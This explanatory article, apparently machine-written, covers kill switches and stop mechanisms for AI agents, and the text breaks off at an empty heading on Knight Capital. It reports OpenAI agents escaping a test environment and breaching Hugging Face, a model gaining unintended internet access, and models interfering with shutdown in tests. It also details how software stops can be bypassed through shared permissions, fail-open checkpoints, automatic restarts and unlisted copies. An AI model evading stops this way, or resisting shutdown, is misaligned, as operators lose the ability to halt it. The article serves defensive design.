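# Hardware, software and model-internal kill switches for autonomous AI systems

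## What a kill switch is and where it can be enforced

A kill switch is a mechanism for halting a system in an emergency, whether or not the system would halt itself. A familiar example is the red button on a factory machine. Pressing it opens the circuit that feeds the motor, so the motor loses power whatever the control program is doing. A stop button on a screen instead sends a message to a program, which stops only if it is still reading its messages, handles this one correctly, and has no other code that overrides the instruction. The on-screen button may therefore fail when the program itself has gone wrong.

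Specialists give different but compatible answers about how far the factory button carries over to AI. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who calls the AI version "more of an aspiration than a reality". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local switch is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Unplugging works for whoever owns the servers and knows that the system is running on them. But an AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, a small control program that gives the model its tasks and carries out its commands. The harness can run on somebody else's computer, and if it loses access to one company's model, it can use another's.

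The question became prominent in 2026 because AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and OpenAI then warned that without adequate safeguards its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

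### Emergency stops, interlocks, dead man's switches and watchdogs

The kill switch on ordinary machinery is the emergency stop, a button or pull cord that a person operates when they see danger. Designers assume the user will be panicking, so they make it easy to see and let a single movement trigger it. They also accept that, unlike a normal shutdown, it may damage the equipment. Because it works only after somebody notices the danger and reacts, under machine-safety standards it is a supplement to guards and other protections that don't depend on anyone's attention.

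An interlock is one of those protections. It lets a machine run only while some condition holds, such as the door of a robot's cage being shut. Opening the door stops the robot without anyone having to decide to stop it.

A dead man's switch lets a machine run only while the operator keeps doing something, such as squeezing a lever. Walk-behind lawnmowers sold in the United States since 1982 have one, and the law requires the blades to stop within three seconds of the user letting go. The switch can fail because it detects only pressure, not whether the operator is conscious. In the Waterfall rail accident near Sydney in 2003, the driver died of a heart attack and his slumped body held the pedal down. Many railways have since added a vigilance control, which sounds a buzzer at intervals and brakes the train unless the driver responds.

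A watchdog applies the same idea to a computer. It is a timer that a program resets with a regular signal. If the program freezes and the signal doesn't arrive, the timer runs out and triggers a stop. Watchdogs share the pedal's weakness, because a program that is doing the wrong thing can still reset the timer. This case is more worrying for an AI agent, since a frozen agent does little harm.

All of these devices work best when they are fail-safe, which means that loss of power or signal causes the stop instead of preventing it. The red button is the standard example. Its contacts stay closed in normal running so that current flows through the wire, and a broken wire cuts the current just as pressing the button does. If current flowed only when someone pressed the button, a broken wire would disable the stop and nobody would find out until they needed it. Brakes on amusement rides are also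 fail-safe, because power holds them open and they clamp when it is lost.

Fail-safe design causes nuisance trips, which are stops when there was no danger, because any loose connector halts the machine. People who find a stop inconvenient tend to disable it. Boat drivers, for example, sometimes tie the kill cord to the boat instead of to their own leg or life jacket, and some have died or lost limbs as a result. Anyone specifying a stop therefore has to treat false alarms as a safety problem as well as a cost.

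Fail-safe design also assumes that "off" is safe. The safe state is the condition a system must reach and hold for the danger to be over. For a circular saw, that is a stationary blade with the power off. But losing motor power does not by itself put a car in the fast lane, or a robot arm holding a heavy load over someone's head, in a safe state. Engineers therefore sort stops into categories by when, or whether, the power goes off.

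### The stop chain

A button is only one part of a stop. The whole sequence, here called the stop chain, has five links:

1. **Detect.** A person or a monitor notices that something is wrong.
2. **Decide.** Someone, or some rule, settles that the system should stop.
3. **Transmit.** The order reaches the place where it can take effect.
4. **Act.** A contactor opens, a brake closes, a server refuses to run the next step.
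5. **Hold.** The system stays stopped until a person deliberately restarts it.

A stop works only if every link in its chain works, so if the links fail independently, the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances for each link. Five links that each work 99 times in 100 give a chain that works about 95 times in 100. If one of the five works only half the time, the chain works about 48 times in 100, and making the other four perfect would raise that only to 50. The chain can be no more reliable than its weakest link. Delays add up along the chain, so a single slow link can account for most of the total delay. In practice, failures are often not independent. A power cut or network fault can disable the alarm and the stop command together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

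An incident at OpenAI shows that a shutdown can be delayed even when detection works. On 20 September 2026, a model in training gained internet access that the company had not meant to give it. According to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), an employee saw the alert within three minutes. The automatic stop did not fire, however, and it was unclear whether staff were supposed to halt the run by hand. They did so two and a half hours later. Carrying out a manual order faster would have saved almost none of that time, because for most of it nobody had given the order.

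OpenAI says teams should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. This rule applies fail-safe design to people by making stopping the default when the evidence is inconclusive. Producing the alerts takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much as the model activity it monitors. A deadline also doesn't remove the incentive to keep a system running. Vermeer pointed out to Hall that shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs, so a company may choose not to use a working switch.

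In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike began selling an "AI Kill Switch" for agents inside a customer's network. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the product terminates an agent where it runs, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its network access. Terminating the agent is the "act" link. Blocking the relaunch is part of "hold", which designers of software stops can easily forget because a program is so easy to restart. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Mitiga competes for the same customers, but the September incident suggests that he is right at least about the timing, since OpenAI knew which run to stop and still took hours to stop it.

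### Software, hardware and the model

The "act" link can sit in three places, and the place largely settles how a stop can fail.

A software stop is carried out by code. The weakest kind is a flag inside the program, which the program is supposed to check now and then. Stops can also come from outside the program. The operating system can remove the program from the processor without any action by the program, and the cloud platform can delete the whole virtual machine.

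A hardware stop relies on circuits, brakes, power supplies or chips that the controlled software cannot rewrite. The red button and Vermeer's cable are both examples. Nitzberg suggested to Hall a more elaborate version for data centres, in which every chip needs a message "from the authorities" each minute and stops working if none comes. This is a watchdog in which the overseer, rather than the controlled system, sends the regular signal, so an AI system gains nothing by behaving as if all were well unless it can forge the message.

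A model-internal stop depends on the AI model itself. It may rely on trained behaviour, such as halting on request, or on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its output. It may also rely on the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, if a developer can arrange them so that the model stops working under certain conditions. Hardware and model-internal stops are together called architectural stops because both are part of how the system is built.

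"Hardware" and "software" are two ends of a range. The safety controller that cuts power to an industrial robot is a physical device with its own wiring, but its processor runs certified code. A lock on an AI chip runs firmware, which is software stored in the device that the manufacturer can usually update. A cloud platform's command to delete a virtual machine is entirely software, yet a program running inside that machine may be unable to block it. A buyer therefore learns more from what the controlled system can access than from whether the product is labelled hardware or software.

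### The placement test

Four questions settle most of what one needs to know about where a stop sits:

1. Does the stop need the controlled system's cooperation?
2. Can the controlled system alter the stop?
3. Does every consequential action pass through it?
4. What happens if the signal is lost?

Most of this test comes from computer security. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that sits between programs and the data or devices they want to use and checks each access against a set of permissions. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor (it is always invoked) or change it (it is tamper-proof), and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second question above covers tamper-proofing, and the third covers whether the monitor is always invoked. The question about cooperation follows from the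 monitor's position, since a program that has to go through a checkpoint cannot opt out of it. The test has no question about size, but unless the monitor is small, nobody can be confident of the other answers. The question about a lost signal comes from fail-safe wiring in machine safety.

The red button does well on all four questions. The control program plays no part in the stop and cannot reach the button's contacts, the motor's whole supply runs through the button, and a cut wire stops the machine. Its one real weakness is on the third question, because it cannot remove energy already stored in a spinning wheel or a raised arm. The stop flag inside a program fails the first two questions outright and usually the fourth, since a program that never receives the message keeps running.

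Most real systems fall between these, and the system OpenAI announced in November 2026 is a good one to try the test on. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) lists these steps. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which it attaches to each request it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on its chips. The engine checks with Control Room before it answers. Once a person or a monitor has marked the job as stopped, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

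The design meets the cooperation requirement because the job gets no more output from the model, even though its own code keeps running and can keep sending requests. There is a sound argument that the design resists tampering, but no proof. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code is scattered and constantly changing, while the inference layer has a few uniform paths. This reasoning is close to Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that agents in the July break-in exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's shared research infrastructure. Control Room is part of that infrastructure, so whether an agent could reach it needs to be tested.

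The third question reveals two gaps. First, Control Room doesn't check models that someone runs outside it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly looks for such cases. Second, because the job's code keeps running after a stop, a script that the model wrote and launched earlier can keep working without further output from the model. Control Room stops the model's output at once or almost at once, but other safeguards must handle the effects of what the model has already done.

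If Control Room goes down and the signal is lost, the system fails closed, and the engines refuse every request until Control Room returns. According to The Insider, this already applied to research on the most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. A fault in one service can therefore halt research across the company even when there is no danger, and OpenAI has evidently decided to accept that. The 35 seconds come from a caching layer that handles the volume of permission checks, and the company says it is working to eliminate the delay. As CIOL notes, though, the delay is measured only from when the order reaches Control Room, and OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor a count of false alarms.

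A stop that consists of the model's trained willingness to halt does badly on the same test, because it depends entirely on the model's cooperation. Its one advantage over every design above is that it remains in place when somebody copies the model's weights to their own machine, at least until they retrain the model. The developer's cables, cloud commands and permission service have no effect on that copy.

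## Deciding what counts as stopped, and how fast

Before choosing where to put a stop, a designer has to specify the hazard, the state that ends it, and how quickly the system must reach that state, because "stop the agent" is too vague to settle any of these. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. If the hazard is a payment to a fraudster, the safe state is one in which no more money can leave the account, and the system has to reach it while the bank can still cancel the payment. If the hazard is a leak of customer records, the agent has to lose its network access instead, probably within the few seconds it takes to copy a file.

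Chemical plant engineers use the term "process safety time" for how long a fault takes to cause harm if nothing intervenes. A stop that takes longer than that has failed, even if every part of it worked as designed.

### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors at once and lets the machine coast to rest. A category 1 stop uses the power to brake the machine under control, then removes the power. A category 2 stop brakes the machine in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards.

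A category 0 stop depends on the fewest components and works even if the controller has frozen, but it can be slow. A spinning part slowed by a constant torque stops in a time equal to its angular momentum divided by that torque. A heavy spindle that friction alone stops in 60 seconds therefore stops in 6 if the motor's braking makes the total torque ten times as large. For anyone within reach of the spindle, category 1 is safer, provided the motor drive still works. A drive fault may be the reason for the stop, so designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the machine is still moving.

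Category 2 suits a robot that is gripping a heavy part, because the arm keeps its hold and can resume work from the same position. But the machine stays powered, so a fault can set it moving again. A device independent of the controller has to detect any such movement and cut the power.

Modern motor drives usually perform a category 0 stop with safe torque off, a function that prevents the motor from producing torque. An AC motor turns because transistors in the drive switch on and off in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the field stops rotating. The drive stays connected to the mains, so restarting is quick. But safe torque off doesn't brake the motor, and a suspended load will fall unless a mechanical brake holds it. It also doesn't make the wiring safe to touch.

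### The rules for an emergency stop

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. An emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with ways of freeing a trapped person. It must also latch, meaning the command stays in force after the operator releases the button, until someone resets it by hand.

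Resetting must only make a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate command to start the machine. The two steps are separate partly because the person at the button may not be able to see whether a colleague is still inside the machine. An AI agent also needs a latch, because many cloud platforms automatically restart a program that has stopped.

Where a site has several stop buttons, the designer also has to define each one's span of control, the part of the machinery it stops. This is easy to overlook with agents. The agents in the July incident at OpenAI belonged to several evaluation runs, so an order to stop one run would have left the others going. OpenAI says it is developing tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task.

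### Freeze, terminate, revoke or finish

The stop categories apply fairly well to software agents. Freezing an agent suspends it with its memory intact, much like a category 2 stop. Investigators can examine what it was doing, and a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor built after a model trained for long tasks misbehaved in internal use. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. However, a frozen agent keeps its credentials, so unfreezing it by mistake restores all its powers. It may also resume with outdated information about prices or files that changed while it was suspended.

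Terminating an agent is closer to category 0. It ends the program, leaves any work in progress unfinished, and discards the agent's working memory. The agent cannot resume, and the evidence in its memory is lost unless another system has kept logs.

Revoking access resembles safe torque off because the program keeps running but can no longer use the systems it has lost access to. OpenAI's Control Room revokes the agent's access to model output. Cancelling the agent's passwords and access tokens cuts it off from the systems it acts on, and also disables scripts it left behind if they use the same credentials. A complete list of those credentials is hard to get. Some tokens also stay valid until they expire because the service that receives them doesn't check with the issuer, and a company can't cancel credentials that somebody else issued. During its July investigation, OpenAI had to contact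 Hugging Face to get exposed credentials replaced.

Letting the agent finish its current transaction is the equivalent of category 1. It makes sense when a half-completed job is worse than a completed one or none at all, as when an agent is moving customer records between two databases. But the current transaction may be the harmful one, and finishing it depends on the agent's cooperation. A designer who allows it should list in advance which operations qualify and set a deadline after which an outside mechanism terminates the agent anyway.

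If operators suspect an agent of misbehaviour, a sensible order is to revoke its access, freeze it, copy its memory, and then terminate it. If the agent has only hit a spending limit, it is probably better to let it finish the transaction.

### Actions already sent

None of these stops cancels an action the agent has already sent to another system. Once a bank accepts a payment order, its computers carry it out without checking whether the sender is still running. Revoking the agent's credentials a second later doesn't stop the payment, because the bank checked them when the order arrived. Somebody has to ask separately for the money to be recalled, and that request may fail. European Union rules on instant payments give banks ten seconds to put the money in the recipient's account, so a stop that takes 35 seconds is too late even if somebody orders it at the moment the agent pays.

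Halting an agent also does not stop other agents from carrying out its instructions. If it has asked another company's agent to order parts, that second agent will continue with the order.

A badly timed stop can also leave it unclear whether an action was completed. Suppose the agent is stopped after sending a payment but before receiving the bank's reply. Its records don't show whether the payment went through, and if it tries again after a restart it may pay twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number attached to the request, which lets the bank's software detect a repeat and ignore it. For jobs that span several systems, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in *Sagas* (1987) that programmers pair each step, such as booking a hotel, with a compensating step, such as cancelling the booking. A recovery program can then undo the steps that finished before the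 halt, though some actions, such as leaking a file, can't be undone.

It is better to delay irreversible actions. If a queue outside the agent's control holds every payment for two hours, a stop that takes one hour can still cancel every payment the agent issued during that hour. The hold has to last longer than the entire stop, which may be impractical for a trading agent but is normal for supplier invoices.

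Without such a queue, someone has to reconstruct afterwards what the agents did. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that it spent about $400,000 on credits for using AI models while investigating the July incident.

### The time budget

Putting a time on each of the first four links in the stop chain gives a budget:

total time = detection + decision + transmission + action

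exposure = rate of harmful action × total time

In a physical machine, the action can take up much of the total stopping time because a robot arm or vehicle has to lose momentum. In software, the last two steps are usually short.

OpenAI adopted a new alert procedure after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says its monitors now feed a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders may end the experiment. Once paged, they have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

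If each of 700 agents takes one action every ten seconds, each takes 180 actions in the 30 minutes allowed for the decision, and the group takes 126,000. The following budget also includes the notification target and Control Room's maximum delay.

| Step | Time allowed | Actions by one agent | Actions by 700 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify staff | 30 minutes | 180 | 126,000 |
| Decide | 30 minutes | 180 | 126,000 |
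| Transmit and halt | 35 seconds | 3.5 | 2,450 |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 363.5 | 254,450 |

The table counts every action, harmful or not. If one action in a hundred does harm, the exposure is about 2,500 harmful actions. But the times in the table start only when a monitor has flagged something, so any earlier delay adds to the exposure.

Eliminating the 35 seconds would cut the total by about 1%, while halving the decision time would cut it by about 25%. Lowering the rate of harmful action helps just as much as saving time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for training frontier models without live internet access, and an agent that can't reach outside systems can do less damage to them in the same hour.

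### How long the real stops took

These targets are upper limits, and staff can work faster. In the September incident, the monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Staff then took two and a half hours to stop the run, for a total of nearly three hours. A 35-second switch would take about a third of 1% of that time.

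In the July incident, detection took even longer relative to containment. OpenAI reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents gained internet access on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the escape, and began containment the next day. A faster switch would not have shortened those 11 days.

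OpenAI had made a partial stop in between, on 5 July, when it took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials for it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, after OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and the escape happened a day later. A separate decision to restart is meant to catch this kind of mistake. OpenAI's planned response protocol will specify who may approve restoration.

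When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In hindsight, the process safety time was over 30 hours, so a procedure that takes an hour would have fitted easily. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new procedure would have prevented the breach, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and the replay didn't test what staff would have done with the alert.

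The 27 June decision is a reason to doubt the new rule, which requires staff to pause unless the alert is a false positive. An accurate alert can still look unimportant. The June responders had an explanation for theirs, and staff in the same position today might well call it a false positive. OpenAI is developing triggers that set a response for each type and severity of behaviour, which should make this less likely if the descriptions are concrete enough for staff to apply in the middle of the night.

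The 30-minute deadline itself appears to stand, since OpenAI gave the same deadline in another August statement. There, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. For Astra, a stronger model, it extended the requirement to all use with tools.

OpenAI has since changed both how it detects misbehaviour and how it decides to stop an agent. For frontier training runs, a reviewing model now checks the agent's work at the end of each turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If misbehaviour starts at a random moment, checks every 30 minutes add 15 minutes to detection on average and 30 at worst, plus the time the review takes. The larger change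 is that the monitoring system can itself send a stop order to Control Room if the problem is severe enough, Diario TI reports. In those cases, the time budget no longer includes 30 minutes of human deliberation.

### Automatic triggers and human confirmation

An operator can also work out the time budget from the harm they are willing to accept. If 700 agents each take one action every ten seconds, limiting them to 100 actions in total after something goes wrong requires the whole chain to finish in about 1.4 seconds. That is too fast for a person to take part, so the operator has to accept an automatic trigger, run fewer agents, or slow them down.

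The argument for human confirmation is that it avoids the cost of false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *H* the harm done while a person checks it, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping automatically is better when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*). If a needless pause costs $500 and half an hour of real misbehaviour costs $50,000, the threshold is about 1%, so an automatic pause would be worthwhile even if 98 alerts in 100 were false.

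In practice, *C* is harder to determine than this suggests. It includes the risk that staff who see false alarms every day will eventually switch the trigger off. It can also exceed *H*, for example when the agent is running a building's cooling system and nobody is ready to take over. Anyone who can fake an alert can also halt the work.

Freezing an agent is far less disruptive than terminating it, which favours having the monitor freeze the agent automatically and a person decide whether to resume or terminate it. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions follows this pattern, but it leaves the decision to the user, who wants the job finished. Someone with no stake in the task would be a better judge. As with a category 2 stop on a machine, a separate monitor should watch the frozen agent's credentials and revoke them if anything uses them.

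If even a freeze is too disruptive, the system can slow the agents while a person checks. Limiting each agent to one action every 100 seconds would reduce the 126,000 actions in the decision period to 12,600.

An automatic stop can fail to fire, as happened in September, so responders need to see whether it has fired and have standing authority to stop the run by hand if it hasn't. OpenAI is also working on an automatic backup for human responders, which would terminate an evaluation if they don't respond to a page within a short time.

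## Software stops and why they can be bypassed

Most stops for AI agents are software because software stops are selective, usually reversible and quick to deploy. They can halt one agent out of 700 and leave the rest working, whereas cutting the power to a server halts every program on it, including other people's. A frozen or disconnected agent can often carry on from where it was. An engineer can send a new rule to thousands of servers in minutes, while fitting a relay to each of them would take site visits.

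A software stop is often enough for ordinary faults too. An agent stuck in a loop, or one that overspends because somebody mistyped its budget, does nothing to keep itself running, so the operating system can end it reliably. Smith's claim in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (2026) that the kill switch is dead but containment isn't goes too far for faults like these. It is more convincing when the program can find weaknesses in the code around it, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. But containment is also largely software, so the practical question is which layer of software carries out the stop.

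### From the flag to the network

The innermost layer is a flag, a stored value that the program reads at set points, such as between tasks. If the value has changed to "stop", the program exits. Because it exits at a point its author chose, this stop is the most likely to leave files in a consistent state, but any other programs the agent has started keep running. The flag also works only if the agent reaches the next check and obeys it. If the agent calls a tool that takes 20 minutes, nothing reads the flag until the tool finishes.

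An operating system can try to end a program in two ways. It can send a signal that lets the program save its work first, but the program can ignore this signal. It can also end the program by force. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then stops giving the program processor time and takes back its memory. A program that is waiting for a faulty disk may stay on the list of running programs for a while, but it executes none of its own code. Forced termination does not cancel tasks the agent scheduled for later, and it does not stop separate programs the agent launched unless the operator has grouped them together. It also depends on the kernel being sound and the agent having no administrator rights over it.

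Terminating a container or virtual machine stops those other programs, because it ends everything inside. A container is a group of programs that share the host computer's kernel but can access only their own files and network. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that breaks out of a container may gain control of the host, while one in a virtual machine would also have to defeat the hypervisor.

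Container platforms normally signal a process to shut down before forcing it to stop. Kubernetes, the most widely used, waits 30 seconds by default before it uses force, so an agent that acts every ten seconds can take three more actions. An emergency stop should skip the wait. Even then, any machines that the agent created elsewhere and any jobs that it handed to other services keep running. Termination also depends on the operator knowing which machine to stop, and on the agent being unable to issue commands to the cloud platform.

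Revoking credentials reaches further because it affects every copy of the agent, wherever it runs. But the agent can still change local files or use anything that doesn't require credentials. Acora's *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent*, an article by an IT services company, therefore treats shutdown as a coordinated process in which the operator has to change permissions, disable the agent's account and close its access to other programs.

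To revoke all of an agent's access, the operator needs a complete list of its credentials, including any the agent found or created. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how long the agent's tokens stay valid. If tokens last an hour and the operator revokes access at a random moment, the agent keeps access for another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. Five-minute tokens reduce the maximum to five minutes, but they need 12 times as many renewals, and if the service that issues them fails, every agent loses access within five minutes.

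The outermost layer is a network cut-off, in which a firewall or switch blocks the agent's traffic. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the cut-off also separates the agent from its model, so it can't generate new steps. An agent with a model on the same machine keeps running and can damage whatever else is there. The cut-off works only if all of the agent's traffic passes through that firewall or switch and the new rule applies to connections already open. Some firewalls check only new connections, so a file transfer in progress would continue. Operators also need a separate network, or the cut-off will block the logs that would show them what the agent is doing, and perhaps their next order to stop it.

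### The Therac-25

All of these layers work best when the code that carries out the stop is separate from the code that has gone wrong. The best-documented example of what happens without this separation is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

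The machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam of roughly 100 times the usual current at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. The machine was dangerous if it fired at the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, because the full beam then hit the patient.

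On AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the beam from firing in that state. On the Therac-25, AECL left most of this protection to software and reused some code from the older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded software design errors but still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion.

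In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error meant it could miss a correction made during that time. The beam kept its X-ray settings while the turntable moved to the position for electrons. The machine paused after firing, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and what looked like an underdose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later estimates put the actual dose at between 16,500 and 25,000. The same error injured a second patient at Tyler three weeks later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced it by practising the correction until they could type it fast enough.

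The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program used a variable to record whether it still had to check the turntable, and zero meant no check was necessary. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the variable instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check and the beam fired with the turntable in the wrong place.

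After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same software error in the Therac-20. His students had been triggering it by typing in unusual settings, but the protective circuits had kept the beam off. Because the only result was blown fuses, people regarded the fault as a nuisance. The same fault became lethal in the next machine because the interlocks had been removed. Anyone who plans to replace a hardware stop with software should therefore find out how often the hardware has tripped and why, since each trip may point to an undiscovered software fault.

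Operators had also become used to the Therac-25 stopping for no good reason. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a pause, the operator could resume treatment with a single keystroke, up to five times before the machine required a full reset, so the stop barely worked as a latch. In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received a severe overdose while the operator pressed the key repeatedly.

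AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It could not reproduce the accident but changed the design and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The machine in Yakima already had this change when it overdosed its first patient that December. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong, whatever the software was doing.

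Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a few coding errors, since complex software will always contain another one. They conclude that the whole system should be able to tolerate such errors. Industry may not have taken this advice. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson writes that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

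### Stops within the agent's reach

An AI agent that can change files and settings can also disable a software stop while pursuing a harmless goal. For example, an agent told to speed up a slow server might shut down the monitoring program to free memory. In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, although the settings were artificial.

An agent can bypass a software stop when the two share permissions, for example when both run under the same administrator's account. Designers can address this by running the stop from a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and giving the agent no right to change the stop's code, settings or logs. This includes indirect rights, since an agent that can edit the script that installs the stop can change the stop the next time the script runs. Designers can detect this weakness before deployment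 by listing every account that can alter the stop, directly or through another program, and checking whether the agent's is among them. Once the system is running, the sign of this weakness is a change to the stop's settings that no person made.

Separate permissions do not help if the stop still depends on the agent's cooperation. The flag and the polite signal both depend on it, and so does a message asking the model to halt, which relies on the model's training. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* observes that even a convincing instruction does little if the agent can keep using its tools. The remedy is a deadline after which an outer layer ends the program by force. The operator can test for this weakness by ordering the stop at different moments and comparing how long the agent takes to halt. If it halts in one second when idle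 but takes four minutes in the middle of a long job, its own schedule is determining when it stops. Some logs don't show this delay because they record the time of the order but not the time the work ended.

### Actions that miss the checkpoint

A company may route an agent's payments through a gateway that checks whether the agent is under a stop order. If the company also gives the agent a web browser, the agent can pay the same supplier through the bank's website, bypassing the gateway. Teams can easily make this mistake because they add tools one at a time, and each looks reasonable by itself.

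The remedy is to block all routes by default and open only those that lead through the gateway. This is inconvenient because someone has to approve each new tool. Staff can check for missed routes every week, without waiting for an incident, by comparing the gateway's records with those of outside services. If the bank lists 104 payments and the gateway lists 100, four bypassed the gateway.

A checkpoint can also fail open, meaning it lets work through when it cannot check for a stop order. Programmers often choose this because the service that holds the stop orders will probably have many routine breakdowns before anyone needs it in an emergency, and each one would otherwise halt the business. But the fault that makes the agents misbehave may also take down the service. In such a common-cause failure, the checkpoint would let the agents keep working even if an operator had ordered them to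 stop.

A lease is a good compromise. The service gives the agent permission to work for a fixed period, the agent's program requests renewal before the period ends, and the gateway refuses the agent's actions once the permission lapses. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and the program renews it every 20. A stop order then takes effect within 60 seconds, even if the service is down. An outage of less than about 40 seconds interrupts no agents, because each has at least that much of its lease left when the outage begins. A longer lease lets agents work through longer outages but also delays every stop that relies on the lease running out. To check for a stop that fails open, the operator can switch off the service during a test and see whether work continues after the last lease expires. Records of an earlier outage may show this without a test.

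### Work that restarts or runs elsewhere

Engineers design large online services to survive the loss of any one machine. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they even plan for somebody pulling the power supply on some of the machines. Typically, a control program compares the number of running copies of the service with the number in a configuration file and starts new ones to make up any shortfall. An emergency stop creates a shortfall just as a crash does, so the control program starts a replacement, often within seconds.

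Queues can also restart work after an agent is stopped. Many systems put a task back in the queue if the program that took it doesn't report that it has finished, and another copy of the agent then picks the task up. If the task itself caused the misbehaviour, the new copy may repeat it.

To prevent unwanted restarts, operators should set the required number of copies to zero in the configuration before ending the programs, and should also hold the queue. The stop order should stay in force until it is reset, and be stored where every new copy has to check it before starting. Signs of unwanted recovery are a copy that started after the stop, or a restart counter that keeps rising after the operator has declared the incident over.

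Copies on other machines are harder to stop because the operator may not know about them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across several computers, so "There's no single plug to pull." A company's agent might have a standby copy in another data centre and a test copy on a developer's laptop, and it may have started helper agents of its own.

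A list of running agents that people keep by hand will soon be out of date. It is better for the platform to refuse to run unregistered agents and to give each helper an identifier that links it to the agent that started it, so that a single order can stop the whole group. A missed copy can usually be detected because the agent's credentials still appear in the logs, or the computing bill keeps growing, after every copy on the list has been stopped. If the missed copy is on a computer outside the company's control, the company can revoke its credentials and its access to a hosted model, but it can't end the program.

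### Knight Capital and the cost of looking for the cause

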